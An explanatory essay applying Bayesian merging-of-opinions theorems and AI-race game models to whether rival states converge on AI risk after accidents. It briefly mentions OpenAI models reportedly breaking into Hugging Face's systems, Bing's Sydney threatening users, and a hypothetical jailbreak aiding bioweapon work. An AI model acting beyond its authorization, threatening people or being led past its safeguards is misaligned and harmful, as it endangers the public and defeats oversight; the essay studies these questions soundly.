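# Why rival states can go on disagreeing about AI risk after seeing the same accidents

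## What it means for two governments to disagree about the same AI accident

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes fail in public. A program may escape the environment its developers built to contain it, or a model may help a user do something it should have refused. Within days, officials in rival countries are reading the same reports, but they may draw different lessons. One government may conclude that advanced AI is inherently dangerous and will become more so, while the other concludes that one company was careless. Since the 1960s, statisticians, economists and political scientists have studied when shared evidence leads people with different starting beliefs to agree, and their work bears on whether further accidents would bring the two governments together.

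Whether rivals hold back depends partly on how much danger racing creates. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country picks a baseline pace or an accelerated pace with less work on reducing risk. Accelerating raises a country's chance of getting there first, but if either country accelerates, both suffer a loss c from dangers such as misuse, loss of control over the AI, or conflict between great powers. Write A for the payoff of being first, B for the payoff of being second, and x for the chance (below one half) that a country at the baseline pace still beats a rival that accelerates. Mutual restraint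 is stable when c is larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B), because a country that accelerated alone would lose more from the added danger than it gained from a better chance of being first. When c is smaller, each country accelerates whatever the other does.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that being first is worth 100 more than being second and x is 0.3. The threshold is then 20, and two governments that both put the harm at 30 can hold back together. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the danger alike. In this model, if one government puts the harm at 30 and the other at 10, the second accelerates. The first will then suffer the harm whatever it does, so it does better to accelerate too, although it would have held back if its rival had shared its estimate.

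### How evidence changes a belief

Working out how far an accident moves a government requires numbers for belief, and the standard choice is probability. A party's *prior* is the probability it gives to a claim before it sees the evidence in question. Its *posterior* is the probability it gives to the claim after taking the evidence into account by Bayes' rule, which carries the name of the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 0.9 that a claim is true leaves 0.1 that it is false, which makes odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

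posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. The pavement outside a car wash is wet on most days, so wet pavement there is only weak evidence of rain.

Suppose two governments are considering two hypotheses about AI accidents. The inherent-risk hypothesis is that failures come from the AI systems themselves and grow with their capability. The operator-error hypothesis is that failures come from fixable lapses by developers and users. Real officials would allow for mixtures, but the arithmetic is simpler if exactly one hypothesis is true. The worried government gives the inherent-risk hypothesis a prior probability of 0.9, and the sceptical government gives it 0.1. After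 each accident, investigators publish either an alarming finding or a reassuring one. The finding is alarming 70% of the time if the inherent-risk hypothesis is true, and 30% of the time if the operator-error hypothesis is true. Both governments accept these percentages and trust the investigators.

An alarming finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 divided by 0.3, or 7/3. One such finding raises the worried government's odds from 9:1 to 21:1, a probability of about 0.95. It raises the sceptical government's odds from 1:9 to 7:27, a probability of about 0.21.

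We can get the second figure by counting cases. Suppose the sceptical government imagines 1,000 possible worlds, with the inherent-risk hypothesis true in 100 and the operator-error hypothesis true in 900. Investigators return an alarming finding in 70 of the 100 and in 270 of the 900. The inherent-risk hypothesis is therefore true in 70 of the 340 worlds with an alarming finding, or about 0.21. The sceptical government has roughly doubled its estimate of the danger but still thinks, correctly given where it began, that the finding is probably a false alarm.

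| Probability of the inherent-risk hypothesis | Before | After one alarming finding | After one reassuring finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried government | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Sceptical government | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Both governments move in the same direction, and neither has reasoned badly, but the gap between their probabilities has only narrowed from 0.80 to 0.75. The worried government's odds are still 81 times the sceptical government's, as they were before the finding, because both governments multiplied their odds by 7/3. More accidents may bring them closer. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 gives a condition under which unlimited shared evidence brings two parties' predictions together.

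The example does not assume that either hypothesis is true. The priors mirror each other, the findings are equally reliable in both directions, and the figures don't describe any actual government. If the operator-error hypothesis is true, the worried government starts further from the truth, and the alarming findings that still come up 30% of the time move both governments away from it.

### What happened, what it shows, what to do

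Two governments that disagree about an AI accident may disagree about the facts, what the facts show, or what policy should follow. More evidence helps resolve some of these disagreements more than others.

The two governments may disagree about the facts, such as whether the system acted without instructions or an engineer had switched off a safeguard, and how far the system got before somebody stopped it. A shared investigation can settle such questions from the logs if both governments see them and trust whoever keeps them. With AI, the keeper is often a private company in the rival's country. The running example has no dispute of this kind, because both governments accept whatever the investigators report.

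People can accept the same facts about an accident and still disagree about what it shows. In the running example, the disagreement comes entirely from the priors. Outside the example, people also differ over the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an event bears on the question. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody in the exchange that followed doubted that the break-in had happened, but many news outlets described the models as "going rogue", while Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, pointed to faulty reward functions on a task that people had directed the AI to do. Hendrix (2026) reported in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* that many observers thought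 OpenAI was shifting the blame from its executives and engineers to its AI.

Distance from the accident can also lower the ratio. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), an opinion column, reports that Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American providers were debating. If it is not, an American accident is good evidence about the most capable systems but weaker evidence about Chinese ones. The columnist instead concludes that if AI that acts on its own is inherently riskier, Chinese systems will probably behave similarly eventually.

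Xu also suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up in order to feel the risks themselves. Someone can hold that view and still accept that AI is dangerous. Governments that agree about the risk after an accident may still choose different policies, or both choose to race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the first country to deploy AGI takes nearly everything and a catastrophe, if one comes, ruins both countries equally. Each country compares its payoff as leader with its payoff as follower. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out and its size doesn't affect the decision. In this model, an accident that convinced both governments that a catastrophe would be twice as bad would not change either one's decision.

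The result is worse if a country believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose it gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 60%. Going first is then worth an extra fifth of the harm a catastrophe would do, so the country has more reason to go first each time it raises its estimate of that harm.

Abraham and colleagues get nearly the opposite result from Tan, since in their model a large enough loss makes restraint stable. Their model covers countries that can still avoid the danger by holding back together, while Tan describes a race already under way, where a country expects its rival to deploy anyway, so waiting would not make it safer. Which description fits a real pair of rivals depends on whether each believes the other would stop, which an accident investigation cannot establish.

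Outsiders can have trouble telling these positions apart because one public statement can fit several of them. The Korea Times column reports that Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and regards calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Officials who say this may think the danger is small. Or they may think it is considerable, but distrust the motives of the people raising it or believe that losing the race would be worse. A refusal to slow down is therefore poor evidence of what a government believes about the danger.

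### The hope that an accident will settle it

Many people who worry about AI expect an AI accident short of catastrophe to help persuade others of a greater danger. They call such an accident a *warning shot*. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) defined the term as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant people, including governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk from AI, meaning a risk to humanity's survival or its whole future. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has a related term, *fire alarm*, for an event that creates common knowledge of such a danger, so that everyone knows of it and knows that the others know. Abraham and colleagues think two rivals need common knowledge of the risks before they can coordinate.

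It is reasonable to hope that some accident will be so hard to explain as operator error that its likelihood ratio is far above the 7/3 in the running example. With a ratio of 20, one accident would raise the sceptical government's probability from 0.1 to about 0.69. Governments find it hard to act on a danger that exists only in argument, and a concrete failure leaves them less to take on trust. Weaker systems will probably also try and fail, clumsily, before stronger ones succeed.

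Gwern Branwen's *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024) argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened its users in 2023, prompted the essay. By definition nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, or people would call it a disaster. It will therefore tend to look amateurish, even funny, as Sydney's threats did to people who knew that the chatbot could not carry them out. Some people will see a warning where others see a minor bug that is soon patched. Branwen makes the same point about the Cold War, when commanders nearly launched nuclear weapons on several occasions. These occasions alarm some people, while others conclude that the system was safe because no launch followed. On this view, demanding to see a warning shot before worrying is circular, because it amounts to promising to be convinced by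 whatever turns out to be convincing.

In Bayesian terms, each observer has to judge an accident's likelihood ratio. The running example hides this because both governments agree in advance on what counts as alarming. If the sceptical government instead treats a near miss as reassuring, because the safeguards held, while the worried government treats it as alarming, the sceptical government's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the worried government's rises from 0.90 to 0.95. The same event has moved them further apart, although both applied Bayes' rule correctly.

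If a warning shot is defined as an accident that changes opinion, it is circular to say that warning shots will change opinion. This is a weaker objection to the hope that accidents will bring rival governments closer to agreement. Before the next accident, officials could write down which findings would alarm them and how much, and people could later check whether such findings changed the officials' views. The possibility of reading an accident in two ways also doesn't mean that people will always split between the two readings.

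Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) give another reason to expect disagreement in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book arguing for a halt to frontier AI development. They think a superintelligent AI that turned on people would leave no survivors, so any disaster people can learn from will come from a much weaker system, and people will be able to dispute what it shows about stronger ones. They imagine a terrorist who tricks an AI into ignoring its safeguards and helping to make a biological weapon. Developers could treat the disaster as a reason to go faster, arguing that the world urgently needs better AI to defend against pandemics, or that a smarter AI would have seen through the trick.

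Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their historical case. Some biosecurity experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that such work had caused the pandemic was reason enough to ban the riskiest of it. As of August 2025, they write, the research continued largely unfettered around the world. The case is less clear than they present it, because researchers still dispute where the virus came from, so governments lacked an agreed account of what had happened as well as an agreed lesson. They contrast it with the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials had already wanted to overthrow its government, and the attacks gave them the opening. On their account, a shock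 can produce drastic action when people in government already hold the view it seems to confirm.

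## The theorems that say shared evidence brings agreement

The American statistician Leonard Savage treated a probability as one person's degree of belief. One objection is that two scientists could then see the same experiment and reach different conclusions without either being wrong. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage showed why the difference should fade. Suppose a person is weighing a list of hypotheses, gives the true one a prior probability above zero, and sees a long run of independent observations whose odds depend on which hypothesis is true. That person will almost certainly become almost sure of the truth. Two people who both meet these conditions will end up agreeing, however far apart they began.

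The two governments in the running example meet these conditions. An alarming finding multiplies a government's odds by 7/3 and a reassuring one by 3/7, so the two cancel and only the surplus of alarming findings matters. A surplus of six multiplies the odds by (7/3)⁶, or about 161, which moves the sceptical government's odds from 1:9 to about 18:1.

| Surplus of alarming findings | Sceptical government | Worried government | Gap |
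|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.377 | 0.980 | 0.603 |
| 4 | 0.767 | 0.996 | 0.229 |
| 6 | 0.947 | 0.999 | 0.052 |
| 7 | 0.977 | above 0.999 | 0.023 |

If the inherent-risk hypothesis is true, the surplus grows by an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per accident. Reaching a surplus of six therefore takes about 15 accidents on average, and reaching seven takes 17 or 18. An unlucky run of reassuring findings would make it take longer.

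If the operator-error hypothesis is true, reassuring findings accumulate at the same rate. After about 15 accidents they outnumber the alarming ones by six. The worried government's probability has then fallen from 0.9 to about 0.053, and the sceptical government's from 0.1 to below 0.001. Under either hypothesis, nearly all of the change comes from the government that started out wrong.

### What Blackwell and Dubins proved

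Savage's argument assumes that the list of hypotheses includes the true one and that observations are independent. Real accidents may not be independent, because developers who repair a fault after one accident make the next one less likely. In 1962 Blackwell and Dubins dropped both assumptions by comparing the two parties' forecasts directly. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarized their theorem as saying that rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree if they have enough data in common. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives the exact conditions.

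Each party starts with a probability measure over endless records of findings. The measure gives a probability to every event that such a record could settle, from "the next finding is alarming" to "in the long run, more than half of all findings are alarming". Write P for the sceptical government's measure and Q for the worried government's. After n findings, each government conditions on them by Bayes' rule and so has a forecast of everything still to come. The total variation distance between the two forecasts is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

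dₙ = the largest value, over all events A, of |P(A given the first n findings) − Q(A given the first n findings)|

The distance dₙ runs from 0, when the forecasts are identical, to 1, when one party is certain of something to which the other gives zero probability. The measure Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P if every event that has probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. The theorem is that if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ tends to zero as n grows, with probability one according to Q.

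Before any accident, the worried government puts the chance that the next finding is alarming at 0.66 and the sceptical government puts it at 0.34, a gap of 0.32. But d₀ is 0.8, because the governments disagree more about whether over half of all findings will turn out alarming in the long run. That event has probability 1 under the inherent-risk hypothesis and 0 under the other, so the worried government gives it 0.9 and the sceptical government gives it 0.1. With only two hypotheses, dₙ always equals the gap in the table's last column. At a surplus of six, the forecasts for the next finding are 0.70 and 0.68.

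The theorem guarantees agreement only "according to Q". There may be endless records on which the forecasts never come together, but Q gives probability zero to the set of such records. The theorem therefore describes what the worried government should expect, and it guarantees nothing if the actual record is one of these. For the sceptical government to expect agreement as well, absolute continuity must also hold in the other direction. It does in the running example, because each government gives both hypotheses some chance. Q can also stand for the process that really generates the accidents. The theorem then implies that a party whose prior leaves room for the real process, in the sense of absolute continuity, will eventually forecast correctly.

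### Why the forecasts come together

The usual proof tracks a ratio, Zₙ, the probability Q assigned to the first n findings divided by the probability P assigned to them. This likelihood ratio compares the two governments' complete views, whereas the ratio of 7/3 compares the two hypotheses. Zₙ starts at 1. An alarming first finding had probability 0.66 under Q and 0.34 under P, so it raises the ratio to 0.66/0.34, about 1.94. A reassuring one lowers it to 0.34/0.66, about 0.52. Under P, the sceptical government's view, the expected value after the first finding is still 1, because 0.34 × (0.66/0.34) + 0.66 × (0.34/0.66) = 1.

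Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. A martingale that never falls below zero cannot swing about forever, and it settles at some limit, Z∞. In the running example the limit is 9 if the inherent-risk hypothesis is true and 1/9 if the operator-error hypothesis is true. The distance between the two forecasts depends on how far Z still has to go:

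dₙ = (the change from Zₙ to Z∞, ignoring its sign, that P expects given the first n findings) ÷ (2 × Zₙ)

At the start, the sceptical government expects Z to rise from 1 to 9 with probability 0.1 and to fall from 1 to 1/9 with probability 0.9. The expected size of the change is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1.6, and half of that is 0.8, which matches d₀. As Z settles, the top of the fraction shrinks to zero. Under Q, the bottom is certain to have a limit above zero, so dₙ goes to zero. While the two governments still forecast differently, new findings will tend to favour one forecast over the other and so move Z. Once Z has stopped moving, the two governments make the same forecasts about future findings.

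Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, found this proof elegant but unintuitive and replaced it with one based on a series of bets. Suppose one government is certain that 70% of accident findings will be alarming, its rival is certain that 30% will be, and neither will ever change its estimate. They can make an even bet of $2.50 on each finding, with the first government winning if it is alarming and its rival winning if it is not. Each expects to gain a dollar per finding, since 0.7 × 2.50 − 0.3 × 2.50 = 1. Over an endless series of findings, each is certain that its winnings will average a dollar, but they can't both be right. The first government assigns probability one to the event that it wins on average, while its rival assigns that event probability zero, which absolute continuity forbids.

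Miller and Sanchirico extend the construction to any disagreement of at least some fixed size that keeps recurring. This makes the theorem less surprising. Two parties who agree about which long-run outcomes are possible have already agreed that neither could win such bets forever, so much of the agreement we might have credited to the evidence comes from this strong assumption.

### When one party rules something out

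Suppose the sceptical government gives the inherent-risk hypothesis a prior of 0 instead of 0.1. No number of alarming findings can raise this, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Its measure is still absolutely continuous with respect to that of the worried government, which gives the operator-error hypothesis a probability of 0.1. By the theorem, the sceptical government is certain that the two will come to agree. The worried government thinks they probably won't, because it gives the inherent-risk hypothesis a probability of 0.9, and if that hypothesis is true, its own belief will climb towards 1 while its rival's stays at 0.

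Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* generalizes cases like this. One can always split a party's probability measure into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to the rival's measure and a part concentrated on records to which the rival gives probability 0. Let δ be the weight of the absolutely continuous part. If the rival thinks possible every finite run of findings that the party thinks possible, the party must give probability δ to their opinions merging and probability 1 − δ to the distance between them rising to its maximum of 1. For the worried government facing a dogmatic rival, δ is 0.1. A Bayesian in this position cannot coherently give any probability to an outcome in between, such as a gap that settles at 0.6 or swings back and forth forever.

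The converse also holds, as Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1994. If a party shares its evidence with a rival and is certain that their opinions will merge, its measure must be absolutely continuous with respect to the rival's.

The two parties cannot solve this by refusing to give zero probability to anything that might be true. That rule works with two hypotheses but not with endless records, because there are uncountably many of them and every measure has to give some events probability zero. For merging to be guaranteed, both parties must therefore give probability zero to the same events. Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality cannot require this, since no single measure exists for everyone to match. Merging can also fail over what we would normally call a small disagreement. Probabilities of 0.000001 and 0 for the same event are an obstacle to merging, while 0.99 and 0.01 are not.

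Miller and Sanchirico point out that the prior that looks most open-minded is among the hardest to change with evidence. A government that treats each finding as the toss of a fair coin gives every possible run of ten findings the same probability, 1 in 1,024. Although this seems to favour nothing, the government is certain that half of all findings will be alarming in the long run, and after a hundred alarming findings in a row it would still put the chance of another at one half.

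How common such failures are depends on where priors come from. A prior over endless records amounts to a list of forecasts, one for every possible history, and Bayes' rule only keeps the forecasts consistent with each other. In 1966 the statistician David Freedman studied what happens when the forecasts are filled in at random. Miller and Sanchirico returned to the question in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* and found that, for a wide range of ways of drawing two priors at random, the chance that the two ever agree about the next observation is zero. Freedman and Persi Diaconis showed in 1986 that in models with infinitely many unknowns, a Bayesian can fail to find the truth even when the prior gives weight to the neighbourhood of the truth.

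Governments do not form their beliefs at random, so the result on random priors is weak evidence about any actual pair of rivals. Officials generally think that accidents have lasting causes, and two ministries that give some probability to every cause on the same short list satisfy absolute continuity. That does not explain how rivals came to share the list. Miller and Sanchirico observe that assuming so much agreement at the start "accomplishes most of the learning by itself". The philosopher John Earman has suggested that agreement on which hypotheses have zero probability might be part of what makes a group of researchers a scientific community. If so, the theorem may fit the two countries' safety researchers better than their security officials.

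### Versions closer to real accidents

Total variation is a demanding measure because it covers the entire endless future, while a government deciding on precautions mostly needs a forecast for the next few years. Kalai and Lehrer defined a less demanding condition, *weak merging*, in which the two parties' forecasts of any fixed number of coming observations converge. QuantEcon gives an example of weak merging without full merging. Two parties disagree about the average value of each observation in a series, and their disagreement about the nth observation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Their forecasts of the next ten observations become almost identical, but their distance over the whole future stays at 1 because the small differences add up to one that an endless record would reveal.

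Weak merging is also easier to get. In *Compatible Measures and Merging*, Lehrer and Smorodinsky relaxed it slightly further, requiring forecasts of the near future to agree only at almost all times, and found many cases in which this holds without absolute continuity. It is enough for one party's measure to spread its probability around the other's. Rivals could plausibly reach this kind of agreement, but it might not settle much between them. The inherent-risk hypothesis is largely a claim about systems more capable than today's, and two governments can make similar forecasts of next year's accidents while expecting very different things of the following decades.

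The theorem also assumes that both parties know exactly what they have observed. After an AI accident, officials may become only fairly confident that a report is accurate. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, now called Jeffrey conditioning, which averages the posteriors for each thing that might have happened, weighted by the probability one now gives to each. Suppose a garbled report leaves the sceptical government 80% sure that the investigators' finding was alarming. Its probability for the inherent-risk hypothesis would be 0.21 after a definitely alarming finding and 0.05 after a definitely reassuring one, so it moves to 0.8 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 0.18.

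Simon Huttegger proved in 2015 that opinions can also merge under Jeffrey's rule, and Stewart and Nielsen's *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* sets out the extra conditions. A party must not expect its confidence in a piece of evidence to drift in a predictable direction. Uncertain evidence must not be able to make an event substantially probable if it had almost no prior probability, however long the process runs. The two parties must also be equally sure of each piece of evidence, which is the hardest condition for rivals to meet. If the worried government is 95% sure that a report is accurate and its rival is 60% sure, the theorem does not apply to them, even though both have read the report.

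The people in a government may also have different priors. Stewart and Nielsen describe a 1990 result by Schervish and Seidenfeld that covers groups. If every opinion in the group is a weighted average of a finite number of basic opinions, and all of them treat the same events as impossible, then after enough evidence every pair of members will have similar opinions. Different priors within a government therefore don't prevent agreement by themselves, but the result doesn't apply if even one faction rules out a possibility that others consider open.

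Vovk's *Convergence of opinions* (2023) removes the phrase "with probability one" and the need for the parties to agree on what is impossible. It replaces probability with money. Suppose one government always puts the chance of an alarming finding at 0.7 and the other always puts it at 0.3. A gambler opens a one-dollar account against each government and bets at that government's odds. An alarming finding multiplies the account against the 0.7 government by 5/7, and a reassuring one multiplies it by 5/3. The two multipliers are swapped for the account against the 0.3 government. Each government must regard the bets against it as fair, because by its own probabilities the expected multiplier is 0.7 × 5/7 + 0.3 × 5/3 = 1.

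Whatever the investigators find, one of the gambler's two accounts grows by a factor of 5/3 and the other shrinks to 5/7 of its size, so their product rises by about 19% with every accident. After 50 accidents the product is above 6,000, so at least one account must hold about $78 or more. The gambler has then won heavily against at least one government at odds that government called fair. Vovk proved that, in general, a gambler has a strategy of this kind that ensures either that the two sets of forecasts converge in total variation or that the winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit. Rivals can still disagree forever, but the record will then discredit at least one of them. Using the result requires numerical forecasts from both governments before each accident, which governments rarely publish.

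These theorems assume that the parties state what they believe. In *Merging and Testing Opinions*, Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) considered an expert who may know nothing and choose a forecast only to look competent. An honest forecast is easy to test. A tester can pick an event that the forecast makes very unlikely and reject the forecast if the event occurs. Catching a bluffer is harder, and they found that it depends on merging.

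Savage's axioms allow a government to be certain that AI will one day cause a catastrophe while giving probability zero to its happening in any particular year. Standard probability theory rules this out, because the zeros would have to add up to one. For any finite stretch of years, such a government makes the same forecast as a rival that is certain the catastrophe will never come, so no one can tell them apart by checking their forecasts against the record. If experts may announce beliefs of this kind, then for any test that honest, informed experts expect to pass, an ignorant expert can pass almost as reliably by choosing forecasts at random in a suitable way. Restricting experts to beliefs to which the Blackwell–Dubins conclusion applies makes possible a test that honest experts expect to pass and that every bluffing strategy fails after some finite run of findings.

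That protection is weak because the run of events that would expose a particular bluffer may never occur. Few officials hold beliefs as strange as the one in the example, but a warning with no date for the predicted harm has much the same effect, since no finite record can count against it.

### What the theorem leaves open

None of these results shows how long agreement will take. Vovk calls his own theorem "merely asymptotic" and traces this weakness to Blackwell and Dubins. Fifteen accidents were enough in the running example only because the governments had two hypotheses to tell apart and knew the odds under each. QuantEcon simulates a harder problem, in which two people watch a coin that might have any bias. One initially expects heads about 11% of the time and the other about 89%, and the coin lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, the total variation distance between their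 forecasts has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. On average, it is still about 0.06 after 10,000 tosses. Their forecasts of the next toss converge much faster, differing by only about 0.01 after 600 tosses.

The distance need not shrink steadily either. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible worlds where two parties start 0.20 apart. Both expect the first observation to widen the gap, one to 0.23 and the other to 0.30. The second observation then brings them into exact agreement. So the theorem is compatible with an accident that widens the gap between two governments, and with a long series of accidents that barely narrows it.

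The theorem also covers only forecasts of what the parties will observe. Two governments could both come to expect alarming findings 70% of the time and still disagree about whether the systems or their developers are at fault, if both explanations predict the same findings.

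## Why disagreement can last when the meaning of accidents is uncertain

Two explanations of AI accidents can predict the same findings if nobody is sure what an alarming finding indicates. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) models people in this position. Their earlier working paper, *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (2006), adds results on how seeing the same evidence can increase people's disagreement.

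In the model, two parties watch the same public series of signals to learn a hidden state of the world. In the running example, the hidden state is whichever hypothesis is true, and the signals are the investigators' findings. Given the state, each finding is alarming with some fixed probability, independently of the others, so the share of alarming findings in a long record settles at that probability. Savage assumed all of this too, but his parties know the probability of an alarming finding under each hypothesis. Here each party has only a spread of guesses about those probabilities. The parties know each other's priors and guesses, but neither treats the other's opinion as evidence.

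### Agreeing on the next accident and disagreeing on the cause

Until now, both governments have been certain of the 70% and 30% figures. Suppose instead that they are 90% sure of them and give a 10% chance to the reverse, with 30% of findings alarming under inherent risk and 70% under operator error. They might doubt the figures because careless companies could blame their software to protect themselves, and developers of dangerous systems could guard them so closely that few failures look alarming.

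Each government now has four possible worlds to consider. Out of 1,000 imagined worlds, it divides them as follows.

| Hypothesis and meaning of findings | Long-run share of alarming findings | Sceptical government's worlds | Worried government's worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk, usual meaning | 70% | 90 | 810 |
| Inherent risk, reversed meaning | 30% | 10 | 90 |
| Operator error, usual meaning | 30% | 810 | 90 |
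| Operator error, reversed meaning | 70% | 90 | 10 |

If 70% of findings turn out to be alarming in the long run, only the worlds in the first and last rows remain. The sceptical government has 90 of each left, so its probability for the inherent-risk hypothesis is 0.50. The worried government has 810 and 10, so its probability is about 0.99. Further accidents can't change either probability, because 70% of future findings will be alarming in both remaining rows.

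Both governments began 0.90 confident that the findings had their usual meaning. The worried government's confidence has since risen to 0.99, and the sceptical government's has fallen to 0.50. They now disagree about the investigations as well as about AI.

The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins still holds for every event that an endless record of findings could settle. When the governments knew what findings meant, "more than half of all findings are alarming" and "the inherent-risk hypothesis is true" were the same event, so agreeing about the first meant agreeing about the second. When the governments are unsure what findings mean, these are different events, and no record settles the second. The next table shows both kinds of disagreement as the lead of alarming findings over reassuring ones grows. The last column is the total variation distance between the two governments' forecasts.

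| Surplus of alarming findings | Sceptical government | Worried government | Gap over the cause | Gap over future findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.278 | 0.969 | 0.691 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 0.435 | 0.984 | 0.549 | 0.126 |
| 6 | 0.487 | 0.987 | 0.501 | 0.026 |
| Without limit | 0.500 | 0.988 | 0.488 | 0 |

At a surplus of six, the governments' beliefs about the cause differed by 0.052 when they knew what findings meant. When they are uncertain what findings mean, the gap is about ten times as large, although their forecasts of future findings are almost identical.

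People usually care about the cause of what they observe. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of the dispute over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, where experts with access to the same data disagreed. They suggest that people who believed the weapons existed thought contrary evidence from inspectors and journalists was biased. Agreeing on how often news reports would mention the weapons would not have settled whether they existed, which was the question that mattered. Likewise, a government deciding whether to restrain its AI developers needs to know why systems fail, because the cause determines whether better procedures would be enough.

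Loh and Phelan (2019), in *Dimensionality and Disagreement*, studied people who hold a separate probability for each question and don't keep track of which belief about the cause goes with which belief about the findings. They found that these people's beliefs converge to the truth when observations open to more than one explanation are rare, and diverge when such observations are frequent. Careless reasoning of this kind can also cause lasting disagreement, but the two governments here have reasoned perfectly.

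### Where beliefs settle

The four-world table is a special case of a formula for the belief that a party holds after unlimited evidence. Write π for the party's prior probability of the inherent-risk hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the whole record, and odds of o to 1 correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + 1/o). After n findings, the party's belief is therefore

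1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × P(record given operator error) / P(record given inherent risk))

Suppose r of the n findings are alarming. If the party knew that each finding had probability p of being alarming, the probability of the record would be pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. Since it doesn't know p, it has to average this expression over the possible values of p, weighting each by how likely it thinks that value is. Let f_I(p) be the weight it gives to p if the inherent-risk hypothesis is true, and f_O(p) the weight if the operator-error hypothesis is true.

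In a long record, only the values of p close to the observed share contribute much to the average. A record with 700 alarming findings in 1,000, for example, is more than two billion times as probable if p is 0.7 as it is if p is 0.6. So if the observed share settles at ρ, the average under the inherent-risk hypothesis approaches f_I(ρ) times a factor that depends only on the record. The average under the operator-error hypothesis approaches f_O(ρ) times the same factor, and the factor cancels when we divide one by the other. The party's belief settles at

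1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × R(ρ)), where R(ρ) = f_O(ρ) / f_I(ρ)

The term (1 − π)/π is the party's prior odds against the inherent-risk hypothesis, which are 9 for the sceptical government and 1/9 for the worried one. R(ρ) is the likelihood the party assigned to a long-run share ρ of alarming findings under operator error, divided by the likelihood it assigned to that share under inherent risk, so a small R favours inherent risk. In the example, R(0.7) is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. The sceptical government's probability of inherent risk becomes 1/(1 + 9 × 1/9) = 0.50, and the worried government's becomes 1/(1 + 1/9 × 1/9), about 0.99. If 30% of findings are alarming instead, R is 9, and the two probabilities become about 0.01 and 0.50.

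The formula does not include the number of accidents. As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, the endless record is equivalent to a single signal, ρ. The governments learn a little more about ρ from each new accident, but once they know ρ, they would learn nothing more about the cause from another ten thousand.

When a party knows what findings mean, only one hypothesis is compatible with the share it expects to see. R is then zero or infinite, and the prior drops out of the formula. Statisticians call this property *identification*. Savage's parties have it, so each is certain in advance that unlimited evidence will lead it to the truth (*asymptotic learning*). Both are also certain in advance that unlimited shared evidence will bring their beliefs together (*asymptotic agreement*).

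Acemoglu and colleagues replace identification with full support, the assumption that a party rules out no long-run share under either hypothesis. R is then always positive and finite, so the party's prior never stops affecting its belief. No party with full support expects ever to become completely certain of the truth. If two such parties interpret findings in the same way but have different priors, they are certain that they will never fully agree. The worried government's odds stay 81 times the sceptical government's, as in the original example. That factor stopped mattering there because both governments' odds went to infinity or to zero, but here the odds stay positive and finite.

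### Doubt about strength and doubt about direction

For disagreement to last, a government has to think it possible that a record full of alarming findings points to operator error. Being very uncertain about how much each finding shows is not enough. Suppose both governments are sure that most findings will be alarming if the inherent-risk hypothesis is true and that most will be reassuring if the operator-error hypothesis is true, but neither has any idea whether "most" means 51% or 99%. The working paper by Acemoglu and colleagues shows that both still expect to learn the truth and to agree, because any share of alarming findings above one half points to inherent risk and any share below it points to operator error.

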